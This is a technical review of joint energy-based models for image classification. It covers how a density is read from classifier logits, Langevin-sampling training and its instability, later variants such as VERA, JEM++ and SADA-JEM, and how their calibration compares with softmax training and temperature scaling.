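A joint energy-based model (JEM) uses one network to fit both the probability of each class given an input and the probability of the input itself. Ordinary softmax training fits only the first. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method and reported that it improved calibration. Training was slow and unstable, and most later work on JEM has tried to fix that.

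### Energy, density and the normalising constant

An energy-based model (EBM) gives every input x a number E(x), its energy, and converts energies into a density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

A density measures how concentrated probability is around a point, and inputs with lower energy have higher density. The normalising constant Z is the total of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs. Dividing each exp(−E(x)) by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If only three inputs existed, with energies 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials would be 1, 0.37 and 0.14. Z would then be 1.50, and the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

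This is the softmax formula with a sum over inputs instead of classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but each image has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. That is too many exponentials to add up, so Z remains unknown. We can still compare the densities of two inputs, because Z cancels in their ratio.

### Reading a density from the logits

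Any function that returns a single number can serve as an energy. Grathwohl and colleagues built one from the logits of an ordinary classifier, without changing the network. We write z_k(x) for the logit of class k on input x.

1. Define the joint density of an input and a class as p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z. The energy of the pair is minus the logit.
2. Add this up over the classes to get the density of the input alone: p(x) = (exp(z₁(x)) + … + exp(z_K(x))) / Z.
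3. Divide the joint density by the density of the input to get the probability of the class given the input. Z cancels, and the result is the ordinary softmax.

The energy of an input is therefore minus the logarithm of the sum of its exponentials:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁(x)) + … + exp(z_K(x)))

Here are two inputs to a two-class network.

| Logits | Sum of exponentials | Energy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
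| 2, 0 | 8.4 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 5, 3 | 168.5 | −5.13 | 0.88 |

Inputs with logits (5, 3) and (2, 0) get the same confidence because both pairs differ by 2. But the first input has about 20 times the density of the second, since adding 3 to both logits multiplies the sum of their exponentials by exp(3). Every softmax classifier thus defines a density over its inputs. Cross-entropy does not depend on the common offset, so ordinary training does not fit this density to the data. JEM training also fits the offset, to make the density match the data.

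Xie and colleagues connected classifiers with EBMs in 2016, but they used the logits to define a separate density for each class, p(x | y). Each density has its own unknown normalizing constant, so the constants don't cancel and the model can't give class probabilities without extra parameters.

### The objective and its gradient

JEM training maximises the logarithm of the joint density, which splits into a classification term and a density term:

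log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The classification term is minus the usual cross-entropy, which the network can compute exactly, so only the density term needs an approximation. Grathwohl and colleagues chose this split for that reason. When they trained the same model on log p(x | y) + log p(y) instead, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.1 percent, compared with 92.9 percent for the original split.

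The density term equals −E(x) − log Z. Training needs only its gradient with respect to the network's weights θ, and this gradient does not require the value of Z. Differentiating log Z gives

∂ log Z / ∂θ = (1/Z) × Σ exp(−E(x′)) × (−∂E(x′)/∂θ)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x′ (for continuous inputs it is an integral). Each exp(−E(x′)) / Z is the model's own probability for x′, so the right-hand side is minus an average over inputs drawn from the model. The full gradient is

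∂ log p(x) / ∂θ = −∂E(x)/∂θ + average of ∂E(x′)/∂θ over x′ drawn from the model

Following this gradient lowers the energy of real inputs and raises the energy of inputs that are likely under the model. If the two inputs in the table were the only possible ones, the model would give (2, 0) a probability of 0.05 and (5, 3) a probability of 0.95. If both were equally common in the training data, the gradient would raise the offset of (2, 0) and lower that of (5, 3). Its size for each offset would be 0.45, the difference between the input's frequency in the data and its probability under the model. The gradient would reach zero once the model gave both inputs a probability of one half.

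The gradient acts on individual logits as well as on their offset. For a real image with logits (2, 0) whose true class has the higher logit, the classification term pushes the logits by +0.12 and −0.12, so their average stays the same. The density term pushes them by +0.88 and +0.12, the two class probabilities. For a sampled image with the same logits, the density term pushes them by −0.88 and −0.12.

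### The sign of the sampling loss

Software for training networks usually minimises a loss, so the density term has to enter with its sign flipped. Minimising −log p(x) means following the gradient of

sampling loss = E(real) − E(sampled)

In terms of the logits, this loss is the log of the summed exponentials for the sampled image minus the same quantity for the real one. If the real image has logits (2, 0) and the sampled image has logits (5, 3), the loss is 5.13 − 2.13 = 3. Training can reduce it by making the real image more probable or the sampled image less probable.

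The pseudocode of Grathwohl and colleagues reverses the two quantities and adds the result to the cross-entropy. Minimising that total would make real images less probable. The gradient formula in their main text is correct, and their trained models generate recognisable images, so the mistake is probably only in the printed pseudocode. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2020) and *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) both give the sign that follows from the gradient.

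### Langevin sampling

The gradient formula requires inputs drawn from the model, and no direct way of drawing them exists. Langevin sampling approximates it by starting from some image and repeatedly changing the pixels:

new x = x − (α/2) × ∂E(x)/∂x + noise

The network's weights stay fixed during sampling. The gradient moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise keeps it from settling at the nearest minimum. In the correct version, the noise on each pixel has variance equal to the step size α. If α shrinks slowly enough and the chain of steps continues indefinitely, it visits images in proportion to their probabilities.

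JEM's sampler departs from this by using much less noise. Grathwohl and colleagues set α to 2, which calls for noise with a standard deviation of 1.41. Noise that large would obscure images whose pixel values run from −1 to 1, so they used 0.01 instead. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whose energy is x²/2, shows the effect. With α = 2, each step subtracts x from itself and adds the noise, so the samples scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1.

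In *No MCMC for Me*, Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020) calculate that such settings amount to multiplying every energy by 20,000 before sampling. An energy difference of 0.001, which should make one image 0.1 percent more probable than another, then makes it almost 500 million times more probable.

### The algorithm

Each update of a JEM takes five steps.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and compute their cross-entropy.
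2. Choose starting images for the sampler. With a probability of 95 percent, take each one from a replay buffer, a store of 10,000 earlier samples. Otherwise start from random noise.
3. Run 20 Langevin steps on each starting image.
4. Add the sampling loss to the cross-entropy, treat the sampled images as constants, and update the weights to reduce the total.
5. Put the sampled images back into the buffer.

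The replay buffer lets sampling continue from one update to the next. Each update runs only 20 steps, but a chain goes through 20 updates on average before noise replaces it, so it gets about 400 steps in total. Without the buffer, Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 steps per update, and even then training eventually diverged.

They also compared sampling by following the energy of the input, as above, with picking a class at random and following its logit. Picking a class gave better-looking images but lower accuracy, 91.2 percent against 92.9, so they followed the energy of the input.

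### Cost and instability

The original models took about 36 hours each to train on one GPU. Yang and Ji (2021, *JEM++*) later ran the official code on their own hardware and measured 30.1 minutes per pass through CIFAR-10, or about 75 hours for the 150 passes in the original recipe.

Sampling takes almost all of this time. In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count one unit of computation for a forward pass, one for the gradient with respect to the pixels, and two for the gradient with respect to the weights. An ordinary update takes 3 units. A JEM update takes 40 for the Langevin steps and 3 each for the real and the sampled batch, for a total of 46, about 15 times as much. Grathwohl and colleagues estimate that each Langevin step takes roughly as long as one ordinary training update, which gives a factor above 20.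 That factor is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which describes the overhead as small.

These figures leave out failed runs. All the original models diverged regularly, and the team had to restart them from saved copies with a new random seed, a lower learning rate or more regularization. Late in training, restarts helped less, and the team doubled the number of Langevin steps to 40. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues report that completing a full run took several restarts and four times the usual number of steps. In Yang and Ji's tests, the official code regularly diverged within 60 passes through the data.

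One cause is an occasional sample in the buffer with a higher energy than random noise. Its gradient can be orders of magnitude larger than those of the other samples, which disrupts the weights. Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and ignoring such samples, but none of these fixes stabilised training without making the model worse. As a side effect of the buffer, samples from young chains almost always looked like frogs, and those from old chains looked like cars.

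It is also hard to tell whether training is working, because computing the model's likelihood on held-out data requires the normalizing constant Z, which is unknown. One can judge generated photographs by eye, but not generated measurements from a particle accelerator.

The original recipe also omits batch normalization so that the output for an image does not depend on the rest of its batch. Removing it raised the CIFAR-10 error rate of the ordinary classifier, a 28-layer Wide ResNet, from 4.2 to 6.4 percent. JEM's error rate was 7.1 percent, so most of its loss in accuracy came from this change and not from the density term. Anyone comparing JEM with a softmax network therefore has to specify whether that network has batch normalization.

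### Samples that do not follow the model's distribution

A sampler that stops after 20 steps, with too little noise, doesn't draw from the model's distribution. The gradient formula then no longer applies exactly, and training can produce a badly wrong density even when the samples look good.

Nijkamp and colleagues tested this on energy-based image models without labels. They ran the sampler far longer than in training. The images, realistic at first, became garish and oversaturated, and their energy fell well below that of real photographs. The models had therefore put most of their probability on images unlike any in the data. They found this defect in every earlier model of this kind that they examined, and concluded that such models shouldn't be described as approximate densities of their training data.

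This happens because the network adapts to the sampler. When the sampler adds little noise at each step, the energy only has to slope steeply enough to carry an image from its random starting point to something realistic in the available number of steps. Doubling the steps doesn't help, because the network learns a gentler slope and the samples end up in the same place. Nijkamp and colleagues did train models whose long-run samples stayed realistic, but they had to tune the noise carefully and run 500 steps per update with a persistent buffer. Starting from random noise each time required about 20,000 steps per update.

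Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues measured the damage with a type of model whose likelihood they could compute exactly. They trained it on handwritten digits by several methods and compared the average log-likelihood of test images, where higher is better. Exact maximum likelihood training reached −791, while training with Langevin sampling and a replay buffer reached −4,207. The images from the Langevin sampler resembled digits, but exact samples from the same model did not.

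None of this invalidates JEM's class probabilities, because they come from the softmax, where Z cancels, and training fits them with an exact cross-entropy. The density is more doubtful, so it is safer to treat it as a score that training has raised on real images and lowered on the sampler's outputs.

### Making the sampling faster and more stable

*No MCMC for Me* replaces Langevin sampling with a second network, a generator that turns random numbers into images in one pass. The method, VERA, relies on another way of writing the normalising constant:

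log Z = maximum over q of (average of −E(x) for x drawn from q + entropy of q)

Here q is the distribution of the generator's images, and its entropy measures how varied they are. For any generator, the quantity in brackets equals log Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the model's distribution, so it reaches log Z only when the two distributions match. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to produce varied images with low energy, and the classifier, which learns to give those images a higher energy than real ones.

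In the test on handwritten digits, VERA's log-likelihood was −1,138, much closer to the result of exact training than Langevin sampling's was. Training JEMs with VERA on CIFAR-10 was 2.8 times as fast as with the official code, and no runs diverged. But the team had to cut the weight on entropy from 1 to 0.0001 for these JEMs, because at higher weights the generator could collapse into producing plain noise. This cut is equivalent to multiplying the energies by 10,000, so VERA's JEMs are not faithful densities either.

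VERA also puts a weight on the classification term. Raising this weight from 1 to 100 increased accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.1 to 93.2 percent but made the generated images worse. Someone who mainly wants a classifier would choose the high weight, which makes the density term a fairly small addition to ordinary training.

The gain in stability was clearest on data other than photographs. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues trained classifiers on four datasets treated as tables of numbers, with ten labelled examples per class and the rest unlabelled. On two datasets, the JEM with Langevin sampling did little better than guessing, with accuracies of 54.2 percent on a two-class particle-physics task and 10.2 percent on handwritten digits. VERA reached 88.3 and 98.6 percent on the same tasks. The original Langevin settings had worked on several image datasets, but evidently don't work on every kind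 of data.

JEM++ keeps Langevin sampling but limits how far a pixel can move in one step, because Yang and Ji noticed that the sampled images contained extreme pixel values when training diverged. They also start new chains from samples of Gaussians fitted to each class's training images, instead of from random noise. These samples look like blurred class averages and are similar enough to real images for batch normalization to work. Batch normalization had failed before because mixing photographs with noise gives misleading averages.

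To save time, JEM++ computes the gradient back to the network's first layer once and reuses it for several small pixel updates, recalculating only the first layer each time. With 10 full gradient computations and 5 small updates after each, a pass through CIFAR-10 took 20.1 minutes instead of 30.1, and accuracy rose to 93.5 percent. Halving the number of full computations cut the time to 12.5 minutes but lowered accuracy to 91.1 percent. Training was much more stable than with the original recipe, though not completely stable.

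### Smoother energies and unaltered images

SADA-JEM, the recipe of Yang and colleagues, makes two changes to JEM++. The first is to train with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), because their plots showed that a trained JEM's energy varied far more sharply with its weights than an ordinary classifier's. For each update, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

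SADA-JEM's other change is to augment images only for the classification term of the objective. Data augmentation, the random cropping, padding and flipping of training images, helps classifiers generalise. JEM had applied it to both terms, so the model learned the density of cropped and padded images and generated samples with borders. This change accounts for most of the improvement in image quality, which is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Yang and colleagues lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 36.6 to 11.4 by removing augmentation from the density term of a JEM++ model that already used SAM.

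SADA-JEM trains stably with as few as five sampling steps. Its listed settings use zero Langevin noise, so each step is plain gradient descent on the energy, which is even further from drawing samples from the model. It also remains limited to small images. Yang and colleagues expect that going from 32 to 224 pixels a side would take many more sampling steps per update, and they identify this added computation as the obstacle to training on ImageNet.

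### Adversarial training in place of Langevin sampling

Yin and colleagues reached ImageNet, at 256 pixels a side, by giving up both Langevin sampling and the likelihood objective. Their method produces contrast images much as an attacker produces adversarial ones. It starts from photographs outside the training set, picks a class, and follows the gradient of that class's logit for 15 to 110 steps, without noise. The network then learns to tell real images from these altered ones. The loss is an ordinary two-class cross-entropy in which the probability that an image is real is

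s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(E(x)))

This loss pushes less on a real image's energy as the image becomes more probable. The original JEM gives every real image a weight of 1, whereas this loss gives it a weight of 1 − s(x), which is 0.11 for an image with logits (2, 0) and 0.006 for one with logits (5, 3). The weight on a contrast image is s(x), which shrinks as the image's energy rises. The energies therefore can't rise or fall without limit, and Yin and colleagues report no divergence in any run.

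The drawback is that the model no longer learns a density, even in theory. Yin and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a flexible enough network and a search that always finds the lowest energy, every real input has an energy of exactly zero. The outputs (2, 0) and (5, 3) would both become (−0.13, −2.13), the logarithms of the class probabilities. The model could then distinguish possible inputs from impossible ones, but not common inputs from rare ones.

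The classification term also changes, because the network trains on adversarial versions of the labelled images. This makes it resist attacks and keeps the energy's gradients from exploding. Training has two stages. The network first learns to classify with batch normalization on. The team then freezes the normalization statistics and adds the density term. Developers can skip the first stage if they already have a robust classifier. The second stage took 20 hours on eight accelerators for the team's most accurate ImageNet model.

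Yin and colleagues report that their method takes 5 to 56 percent more computation than adversarial training. By their way of counting, adversarial training with ten attack steps, as on CIFAR-10, already takes almost eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The method also needs outside images, so a fair comparison would let the baselines use them too. The team selected each final network by the quality of its generated images, which isn't how one would choose a classifier for accuracy or calibration.

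The next table compares the recipes by accuracy. The softmax figures come from Yang and colleagues, and their network has batch normalization.

| Training | Source of contrast images | Batch normalization | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 20 Langevin steps | Removed | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| VERA, classification weight 100 | Generator | Removed | 93.2% | 72.2% |
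| JEM++, 10 full gradients | Clamped Langevin steps | Yes | 93.5% | 74.5% |
| SADA-JEM, 10 steps | Gradient steps without noise | Yes | 96.0% | 76.4% |
| Yin and colleagues, 40 or 45 steps | Altered outside images | Frozen in the joint stage | 91.9% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary softmax | None | Yes | 96.2% | 81.3% |
| Ordinary softmax with SAM | None | Yes | 97.2% | 83.4% |

SADA-JEM is almost as accurate as the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, but SAM improves the ordinary classifier too. Compared with an ordinary classifier trained with SAM, SADA-JEM is 1.2 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 7 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. In Yin and colleagues' model, most of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from adversarial training, which had already lowered accuracy to 92.4 percent before the joint stage. On CIFAR-100, the joint stage itself lowered accuracy from 72.2 to 65.8 percent. Running five more steps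 per contrast image improved the generated images but lowered accuracy to 60.1 percent.

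## Measured gains over ordinary softmax training

The claim that energy-based training improves calibration began with a CIFAR-100 experiment in which a joint energy-based model (JEM) had less than a quarter of the calibration error of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. Papers on later versions of the method reported even smaller errors on small images. On ImageNet, however, an energy-based hybrid published in 2026 was much worse calibrated than comparable classifiers without the energy term.

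### The original experiment

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, once with cross-entropy alone and once with the density term added. They focused on CIFAR-100 because even the best classifiers at the time had only about 80 percent accuracy, which left plenty of room for overconfidence. They computed the expected calibration error (ECE) with 20 equal-width bins.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10 but kept only 4,000 of the labels. The JEM also trained on the remaining images, because its density term, unlike cross-entropy, doesn't need labels.

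| Data | Training | Accuracy | ECE (points) | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 74.2% | 22.3 | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | JEM | 72.2% | 4.9 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | Softmax | 78.0% | 18.2 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | JEM | 74.9% | 13.7 | 55% |

The last column gives each ECE as a share of the classifier's error rate. If a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Mean confidence can't exceed 100 percent, so the ECE can't exceed the error rate. A share of 100 percent would mean that such a classifier was completely certain of every prediction.

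The softmax network on CIFAR-100 was right 74.2 percent of the time, with a mean confidence of about 96.5 percent. If the JEM's remaining calibration error was also overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 77 percent. In that case, adding the density term lowered mean confidence by almost 20 points. It also led to about 200 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

Grathwohl and colleagues describe the JEM as "nearly perfectly calibrated", which is too generous. With 20 bins and 10,000 images, sampling noise alone would produce a calibration error of at most about 1.6 points at this accuracy, so most of the JEM's 4.9-point error is real miscalibration.

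With 4,000 labels the gain was much smaller, and the JEM remained badly overconfident. It was 3 points less accurate than the softmax network, although it was also trained on the remaining images without labels. Grathwohl and colleagues were surprised that the unlabelled images did not improve accuracy.

### Conflicting figures for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 with all its labels, Grathwohl and colleagues write that the JEM was better calibrated than the softmax classifier, but that both were well calibrated because they were so accurate. Later papers disagree about the numbers. In the supplement to JEM++, Yang and Ji give the original JEM an ECE of 4.2 points. The SADA-JEM paper by Yang and colleagues repeats that figure and gives 5.5 points for the softmax classifier. Other reported figures are 2.9 points for the JEM and 2.7 for the baseline, which would mean no gain.

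The pair of 5.5 and 4.2 fits the original paper better because it agrees with the statement that calibration improved. It also fits the pattern in the table. The original softmax network had no batch normalization and an error rate of 6.4 percent on CIFAR-10. An ECE of 5.5 points is 86 percent of that error rate, the same share as on CIFAR-100.

The ECE of 2.7 points may come from a different baseline, the same architecture with batch normalization. That network has an error rate of about 4 percent, so overconfidence alone could not give it an ECE of 5.5 points, but 2.7 would be unremarkable. Nothing in the original text confirms this guess. If it is right, the JEM was better calibrated than the weaker softmax network but worse calibrated than the one with batch normalization.

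Either way, the effect on CIFAR-10 is small. Noise in a test set of 10,000 images would normally be enough to produce a difference of 0.2 points, but not a gain of 1.3 points. An ECE of 4.2 points also isn't especially good, since Guo and colleagues measured between 3.0 and 4.6 points for five uncorrected softmax networks on the same dataset.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Grathwohl and colleagues used a weak baseline on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues later trained a softmax classifier with batch normalization that reached 81.3 percent accuracy, 7 points higher. Overconfidence could give this classifier an ECE of at most 18.7 points, equal to its error rate and 3.6 points below the original baseline's ECE. At least 3.6 points of the original 17.4-point gain therefore depend on the choice of baseline.

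The lack of weight decay is a more likely cause of the baseline's poor calibration than the missing batch normalization. Weight decay usually reduces overconfidence, and Grathwohl and colleagues don't list it among their settings. The missing batch normalization probably isn't the direct cause, because Guo and colleagues found that adding it made calibration worse.

A better baseline would shrink the gain on CIFAR-100 but probably not remove it. The Wide ResNet and the 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested on that dataset had ECEs of 15.0 and 16.5 points, still more than three times the JEM's.

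The two networks may also have differed in more than the density term. The team restarted diverging JEMs with lower learning rates and extra regularization, which can affect confidence on their own, and presumably trained the softmax network without these changes.

The paper reports one ECE for each classifier, without repeated runs or confidence intervals. Sampling noise can't explain the result on CIFAR-100, since a test set of 10,000 images gives each ECE a standard error of only about 0.4 points. But that standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, which matters more for a method as unstable as this one.

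Grathwohl and colleagues also report no proper score. The JEM's confidence was closer to its accuracy, but its accuracy was lower, and ECE doesn't measure whether the model's confidence separated correct from wrong predictions any better. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), a proper score, would have combined these effects in one number.

Finally, these experiments used only 32×32-pixel images. The method was already slow and unstable at that size, so the experiments could not show whether the gain carries over to the larger images most applications use.

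### Later energy-based classifiers

The next table shows how ECE on CIFAR-10 changed as the recipes improved. The softmax row gives the accuracy of the network without batch normalization, because the reported ECE appears to be for that network. JEM++ has a range because the supplement covers two sampler settings.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE (points) | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
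| Softmax | 93.6% | 5.5 | 86% |
| JEM | 92.9% | 4.2 | 59% |
| JEM++ | 91.1–93.5% | 2.35 | 26–36% |
| SADA-JEM, 10 steps | 96.0% | 2.04 | 51% |
| Generative max-Mahalanobis classifier | 94.1% | 1.33 | 22% |

JEM++ also improved calibration on CIFAR-100. Yang and Ji report an ECE of 3.3 points, compared with 4.87 for the original JEM, and found both models better calibrated than the softmax classifier. But JEM++ differs from JEM in its sampler, starting images, optimizer and use of batch normalization, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

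SADA-JEM has about half the ECE of the original JEM, but most of that improvement comes from higher accuracy. Its error rate is 4.0 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for JEM. JEM's ECE is 59 percent of its error rate. At the same ratio, an error rate of 4.0 percent would give an ECE of about 2.4 points, close to SADA-JEM's 2.04.

The comparison with softmax has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues trained SADA-JEM with batch normalization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), both of which also make a softmax classifier more accurate. Their calibration comparison covers JEM and the standard softmax classifier, but not softmax with SAM. Their softmax classifier with batch normalization had an error rate of 3.8 percent on CIFAR-10, so overconfidence could give it an ECE of at most 3.8 points, not 5.5. SAM reduced the error rate to 2.8 percent, which lowers the limit to 2.8 points. SADA-JEM's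 advantage in ECE over softmax with SAM could therefore be at most about 0.8 points, and there may be none.

Yang and colleagues also noticed that more sampling steps made SADA-JEM slightly more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. If calibration improved because the density was more accurate, one might expect longer sampling to help.

The lowest ECE in the table comes from a different kind of classifier. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More*, replace the usual last layer with fixed points, one for each class, in the space of the network's features. The energy of an image paired with a class depends on the distance d between the image's features and that class's point:

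E(x, y) = d² / (2γ²)

Applying the softmax to the negatives of these energies gives the class probabilities. Training lowers the energy of real images paired with their true classes and raises the energy of sampled pairs. There is no separate cross-entropy term.

γ² sets the overall level of confidence. Suppose the squared distances to two class points are 10 and 14. With γ² = 1, the energies differ by 2 and the confidence is 0.88. With γ² = 2, they differ by 1 and the confidence is 0.73. After training the network, the team sets γ² to the average squared distance, per feature, between the training images and their class points. γ² works much like a temperature, but they fit it to distances in the training set instead of to held-out NLL.

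The classifier's ECE of 1.33 points could therefore come from the energy-based training, the fixed class points or the choice of γ². Isolating the effect of the training would require a comparison with the same classifier trained without sampled images, which was slightly more accurate, at 94.3 percent. The paper's comparison figure of 4.18 points is evidently the ECE of the original JEM, which has neither fixed class points nor a scale fitted after training.

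JEM++, SADA-JEM and the max-Mahalanobis classifier all come from one group at Georgia State University. The group built on the official JEM code or followed its settings, so these three results are not fully independent confirmations of the original JEM result.

A third team, Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), reports in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications* that its JEM improved accuracy and calibration over a purely discriminative classifier, most of all when labels were scarce or the task was hard. This is plausible because harder tasks leave more room for overconfidence. The finding only partly matches the original results, in which the gain was largest on CIFAR-100 but fairly modest with 4,000 labels.

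The training objective also rewards mutual information between images and labels, which should make the network's predictions more confident. In the original experiment, the density term lowered confidence, so the two terms would have to be tested separately to explain the improvement.

The VERA paper, *No MCMC for Me*, lists calibration among the benefits of JEM but doesn't measure calibration. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues report accuracy, image quality and detection of unfamiliar inputs on image data, but only accuracy for their classifiers on tabular data. VERA's calibration can't be inferred from JEM's, because the most accurate version of VERA gives the classification term 100 times the weight of the density term and may therefore behave much more like an ordinary softmax classifier.

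### ImageNet

The energy-based hybrid that Yin and colleagues scaled to ImageNet gives the clearest evidence that energy-based training does not always improve calibration. The conference version, *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), includes reliability diagrams for three datasets. The baseline classifier used only adversarial training, and none of the classifiers had temperature scaling.

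| Data and network | Steps per contrast image | ECE, adversarial training alone | ECE, with energy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 40 or 50 | 3.39 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 45 or 50 | 4.23 | 18.35 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15 | 9.16 | 15.00 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 30 | 9.16 | 24.64 |
| ImageNet, wider ResNet-50 | 30 | 2.66 | 20.20 |
| ImageNet, wider ResNet-50 | 65 | 2.66 | 34.74 |

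The energy term halved the ECE on CIFAR-10 but more than quadrupled it on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it made calibration worse in every case. For both ImageNet networks, the version with more steps per contrast image was worse calibrated.

Lower accuracy explains only part of this. In the main results, for models trained on slightly larger images, the wider network's accuracy fell from 71.3 percent with adversarial training alone to 58.8 percent with 65 steps of joint training. If calibration was similar at that size, mean confidence rose from at most 74 percent to about 93 percent, so joint training made the network less accurate but more confident. In the original JEM experiment, confidence fell.

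Yin and colleagues describe the hybrid as more overconfident on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and suggest that prioritizing image quality may harm calibration. The ECEs on ImageNet support this, since the extra steps improved the generated images. The experiment doesn't test the original JEM objective, because the hybrid learns to tell real images from altered ones without fitting a density, and its classification term uses adversarial images. The experiment also lacks an ordinary softmax baseline. The results show that adding a generative term to a classifier doesn't reliably improve calibration, but they don't show whether Langevin-trained JEMs would remain well calibrated at this scale.

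A third method in the same study erred in the opposite direction. RATIO, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on images from outside the training set, had an ECE of 19.35 points and an error rate of 7.8 percent on CIFAR-10. Overconfidence can't produce an ECE that far above the error rate, so RATIO must have been mostly underconfident.

Calibration still gets little attention in research on hybrid models. In their main results, Yin and colleagues compare more than a dozen such models by accuracy, resistance to attacks and the quality of generated images. They report calibration for their own models in an appendix.

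## Energy-based training compared with cheaper calibration methods

Two papers from 2021 compare energy-based training with calibration methods that need less compute, one on images and the other on text. On images, a joint energy-based model (JEM) did no better than temperature scaling, but a newer energy-based method did better. On text, whether energy-based training did better depended largely on which data the other methods could use.

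### An extra output for uncertainty

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration*, attribute overconfidence to the softmax, which must divide all the probability among the known classes even when an image resembles none of them. Their method, EOW-Softmax, adds an uncertainty logit to a K-class network and applies the softmax to all K + 1 logits. Suppose the logits of two classes are 2 and 0. With an uncertainty logit of −3, the confidence is 0.88, about the same as without it. With an uncertainty logit of 1, the uncertainty class receives 24 percent of the probability and the confidence falls to 0.67.

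No training image has the label "uncertain", so the method has to generate its own examples. It defines the energy of an input as the logarithm of the extra probability, which means that inputs the network treats as familiar have low energy. Langevin sampling looks for such inputs, and the network then learns to assign them to the extra class. The loss is

−log h_y(x) − λ × log h_{K+1}(x′)

Here h denotes the softmax probabilities, x is a real image of class y, x′ is a sample, and λ weights the second term. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy with one extra class, so it also lowers the probability of that class on real images. Each update runs 100 sampling steps. To save time, these steps change features inside the network instead of pixels.

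In a JEM, adding the same number to all the class logits changes the density but not the confidence. In EOW-Softmax it changes both, because the extra logit does not change, so the density term can act on confidence directly.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that training makes the total probability of the K real classes proportional to the density of the data. They assume in the proof that the sampler's density is proportional to the extra probability, but under their definition of the energy, the sampler's density is proportional to 1 divided by that probability. The proof doesn't cover their method as described, so the evidence for EOW-Softmax is its results.

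### Results on images

The comparison includes one strong method with no energy term, called DBLE. In *Distance-Based Learning from Errors for Confidence Calibration*, Xing, Arık and colleagues (2019) train a network to classify each image by its distance from the centre of each class in feature space. A small second network learns from the misclassified training images how far to shift a new image's features at random. Averaging over these shifts lowers the confidence of doubtful predictions.

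The next table gives accuracy in percent, expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, computed with 15 bins, and negative log-likelihood (NLL). The networks are VGG11 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Wang and colleagues report averages over five random seeds. The last row comes from Xing and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy / ECE / NLL | CIFAR-100: accuracy / ECE / NLL | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy / ECE / NLL |
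|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5 / 6.30 / 0.43 | 71.6 / 19.1 / 1.58 | 46.7 / 25.2 / 2.95 |
| Label smoothing | 90.7 / 2.70 / 0.38 | 71.9 / 3.30 / 1.39 | 47.2 / 5.60 / 2.93 |
| Mixup | 90.6 / 3.30 / 0.37 | 71.9 / 2.90 / 1.44 | 46.9 / 6.80 / 2.66 |
| Temperature scaling | 89.8 / 3.10 / 0.33 | 69.8 / 2.50 / 1.23 | 45.0 / 4.80 / 2.59 |
| JEM | 90.4 / 3.30 / 0.34 | 70.3 / 2.46 / 1.31 | 46.0 / 5.42 / 2.47 |
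| DBLE | 90.9 / 1.50 / 0.29 | 71.0 / 1.10 / 1.09 | 46.5 / 3.60 / 2.38 |
| EOW-Softmax | 90.2 / 1.57 / 0.25 | 71.3 / 1.08 / 1.03 | 47.0 / 3.45 / 2.22 |
| Ensemble of four networks | 92.4 / 1.8 / 0.26 | 73.6 / 1.3 / 0.82 | 51.3 / 2.4 / 1.81 |

The JEM and all the methods that need less compute had a far lower ECE than ordinary training. The JEM beat temperature scaling on ECE only on CIFAR-100, and the 0.04-point difference is far too small to matter. Temperature scaling did better on the other two datasets in the table and on handwritten digits. Label smoothing also beat the JEM on CIFAR-10.

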